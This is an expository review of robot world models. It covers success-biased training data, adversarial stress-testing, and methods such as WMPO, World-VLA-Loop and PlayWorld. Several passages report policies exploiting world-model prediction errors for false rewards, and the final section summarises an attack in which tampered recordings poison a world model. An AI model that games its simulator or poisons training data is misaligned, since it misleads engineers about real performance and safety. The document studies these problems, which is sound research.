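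The training data are a likely cause. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, consists mainly of successful runs. If almost every gripper that closes near a cup in the recordings lifts it, a model can fit the data well by predicting a lift whenever a gripper closes near a cup, without learning that a position error of two centimetres changes the result.

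### Missing and invented failures

An attacker that relies on a generative model with inaccurate physics can miss real failures and train the policy on failures that would not happen on a real robot. The attack can make both problems worse.

Suppose the sorting arm misses a tin in 10 per cent of real runs, but its world model shows a miss in only 0.1 per cent of videos. The model also shows tins slipping out of a firm grip in 4 per cent of videos, which never happens in reality. An attacker with AD-RRL's cap may make any event at most 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, the limits are:

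| Event | Real runs | Ordinary videos | Attacker's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper misses the tin | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tin slips from a firm grip | 0% | 4% | 40% |

If slips and misses are the two worst events in the model, the attacker makes both as frequent as α allows. Training then includes 40 invented slips for every miss, and misses are still ten times rarer than in the workshop. For misses, training against the attacker would therefore be easier than practising on the real arm. A smaller α would allow more misses, but also more slips.

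The attacker in *StressDream* has no such cap and might find the rare videos of a miss, but a longer search will not help if the model never generates one. Using the results to choose between actions can also wrongly favor an action whose failures the model never generates. Suppose the world model correctly shows that a dropped tin may bounce out of the tray, but never shows that a tin set down on its rim may topple. The engineer will then choose to set the tin down on its rim.

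Invented failures teach the policy to avoid dangers that do not exist. In the example, it might learn to lift every tin slowly or to grip the tins so hard that it dents them. The arm would still complete the task, so an engineer who measured only the success rate might not notice the slowness or the dents.

### Training the world model on the policy's own failures

Zhu and colleagues address the missing failures by fine-tuning the world model on real runs of the policy that will train inside it. These runs contain the mistakes this policy makes, which successful demonstrations leave out. WMPO then improves the policy by reinforcement learning in the world model. From one real starting image, it generates a group of runs, a separate network judges each as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = 0), and the program calculates

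advantage of run i = ( Rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of the actions taken in runs with a positive advantage. If every run in a group has the same result, the program discards the group and generates another.

A world model biased towards success wastes most of this effort. If the policy fails in 40 per cent of runs and the model reproduces this rate, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of eight runs will have the same result throughout. If the model shows failures in only 2 per cent of runs, about 85 per cent of groups (0.98⁸) will consist entirely of successes.

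WMPO was tested on four simulated tasks against GRPO and DPO, which learn from the same number of real runs without a world model. GRPO applies the formula above to real runs, and DPO trains on pairs of successful and failed runs.

| Real runs collected | Starting policy | GRPO | DPO | WMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 33.6% | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| 1,280 | 33.6% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

The policy also learned to correct itself. In one task, it had to fit a square part over a peg, and no demonstration showed the part hitting the peg. When this happened, the starting policy kept pushing until time ran out, whereas the WMPO policy lifted the part, realigned it and tried again.

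On a real robot, a similar task left only 5 mm of clearance. The starting policy succeeded in 53 per cent of 30 trials, DPO in 60 per cent and WMPO in 70 per cent. WMPO succeeded in five more trials than the starting policy, a difference that chance could explain. These experiments also test the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning on failures contributed.

*World-VLA-Loop* provides more direct evidence on that question. For each task, Liu and colleagues collected about 50 successful runs and 50 near misses, in which a small position error spoils the attempt. They also trained the world model to predict success along with the images:

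loss = video loss + λ · Σ ( r̂ₜ − rₜ )²

where rₜ records whether the task has succeeded at time t, r̂ₜ is the model's prediction, and λ sets the weight of this term. The extra term penalises the model for confusing a near miss with a success, even if the two look almost the same. The researchers then removed each component and measured how often the video ended in the same result as the real run, using 50 runs per task.

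| World model | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without success prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |
| Without near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |

Without near misses in its training data, the model matched the real robot's result only slightly more often than a coin toss would. A model that always showed success would do about as well if half of the test runs succeeded. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the bias comes largely from the data and that a modest number of recorded failures can reduce it.

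### Improving the world model and the policy in turn

A world model fitted to one policy becomes less suitable as that policy changes, because the new policy makes different mistakes. *World-VLA-Loop* therefore repeats the following cycle:

1. The researchers fine-tune the world model on successful runs and near misses.
2. The policy trains inside the world model by reinforcement learning.
3. The improved policy runs on the real robot, and the researchers record its successes and failures.
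4. They add these recordings to the dataset and start again.

The method was tested on two real tasks, with 30 trials for each figure.

| | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After one round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After two rounds | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The policy restarted from its original parameters in the second round, so the additional gain should come from the better world model rather than from further training of an already improved policy. That gain is only four trials on each task and could be due to chance, but the total improvement over both rounds is much too large to be explained that way.

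In the first round, the policy also exploited an error in the world model. It learned to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the model wrongly predicted the result of that movement. Real recordings of the mistake corrected the second world model, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

Neither WMPO nor *World-VLA-Loop* includes an attacker. Their recordings cover mistakes that the current policy makes by itself, and may not contain the rarer events that an attacker would steer the world model towards. PROWL's policy deliberately searches for the world model's prediction errors, but it does so in Minecraft, where the true outcome is always available. On the sorting arm, an engineer would have to replay the actions from the attacker's videos on the real robot and add the results to the training data.

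### Unattended play and the case against worrying

Yin and colleagues collected failures from robot play instead of waiting for a particular policy to fail. In PlayWorld, a vision-language model proposes a task based on what is on the table, such as moving a block onto a cube, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model attempts it. Unusual wording makes the VLA behave less predictably, which produces missed grasps, slips and collisions. The robot can play unsupervised for up to eight hours, and the researchers trained their world model on 30 hours of recorded play.

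Even with only six hours of each kind of data, a model trained on play predicted failures better than one trained on human demonstrations. On a measure of visual difference from the real video, its error was 18 per cent lower for missed grasps and 13 per cent lower for slips, but only 2 per cent lower for successful runs. Across 18 policies, success rates in the full PlayWorld model and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.88. Training in this model improved policies' success rates on the real robot by up to 65 per cent.

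Yin and colleagues also report evidence that hallucinations may do less harm than expected. In several runs with less accurate world models, the policy partly learned to exploit false predictions, using movements that earned a high reward in the model but made little sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the real robot.

They suggest that the policy learned something useful from the accurate predictions while also adapting to invented failures. On the real robot those failures never occurred, so the policy never used what it had learned about them. A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows when this reasoning holds. If J* is the highest average reward that any policy can achieve and J(π) is the average reward of the learned policy, then

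J* − J(π) = Σₜ average over states s that π really reaches at time t of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

V*(s) is the reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the reward if the learned policy chooses the next action a and the best policy takes over afterwards. The sum includes only states that the robot really reaches. If the sorting arm has learned a pointless way to retrieve a tin that has sunk into the table, it loses no reward, because no tin ever sinks. But if it has learned from invented slips to lift tins slowly, it loses reward every time it lifts one.

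The explanation therefore covers only the policy's responses to states that never occur in reality, not precautions it takes in ordinary states. It is also a hypothesis, and it does not fully match the observation, since the policies were exploiting false rewards as well as adapting to false failures. The training method may also have limited the damage, because it left the original diffusion policy unchanged and learned only which initial noise to give it. The actions therefore probably stayed fairly close to those in the demonstrations.

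In the same paper, however, some policies that trained in the world model based on demonstrations became worse on the real robot, because they exploited failures that the model had mistaken for successes. Long training could also reduce success on the real robot while the score inside the model kept rising. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping early on the basis of real trials, or keeping the policy close to its original version. None of their experiments used an attacker, and an attacker would increase the share of training spent on invented failures. Their finding is therefore encouraging for ordinary training in an imperfect model, but provides little evidence about adversarial training.

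### Flagging unreliable predictions

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* proposes that hallucinations concentrate in situations and actions that the training data barely cover. If so, engineers could use simple measures of coverage to detect them and decide where to collect more data. The paper examines this with 427 hours of recordings from 210 simulated tasks, for which a simulator can supply the true outcome.

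One possible measure would resemble RoboART's anomaly score, which is the distance from a new situation to the nearest recorded ones. It would have to include the robot's action as well as the image, because an unfamiliar movement can be hard to predict even in a familiar scene.

Engineers could also train several world models on the same recordings and compare their predictions. Let Pᵢ be the share of videos from model i in which a planned movement fails. The disagreement is

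u = standard deviation of P₁, P₂, …, P_M

If three models show a spill in 2, 5 and 60 per cent of videos, at least one of them must be badly wrong. If all three show it in about half, the outcome may depend on chance. Several videos from a single model could not distinguish these cases, because the videos would vary in both. However, models that agree can still be wrong. For example, three models trained on successful demonstrations may all predict that a gripper never misses.

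An attacker's objective could include a penalty on disagreement:

maximise C − λ · u

where C measures how bad the outcome is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This would remove some invented failures, but also real ones in situations that nobody has recorded much, which are often those an engineer most needs to find. It would be more useful to replay the flagged movements on the real robot, at a safe speed, and train the world model on the results.

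Yin and colleagues considered using uncertainty to direct their robot's play but found this difficult to do reliably, so they varied the instructions instead. Uncertainty estimates can be unstable and change whenever the world model is updated, which also makes the robot harder to supervise.

### Tampered training data

An attacker may also cause a world model's errors deliberately. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (June 2026) report in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* that someone who supplies robot recordings can tamper with them so that they look safe but cause a world model to generate harmful training data. A policy trained on that data can learn the harmful behaviour. They demonstrated the full attack on a reinforcement-learning policy, but only a proof of concept for VLAs. Because the tampered recordings can pass inspection, engineers who buy or download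 recordings also need to check what the world model generates from them and test the finished policy outside that model.
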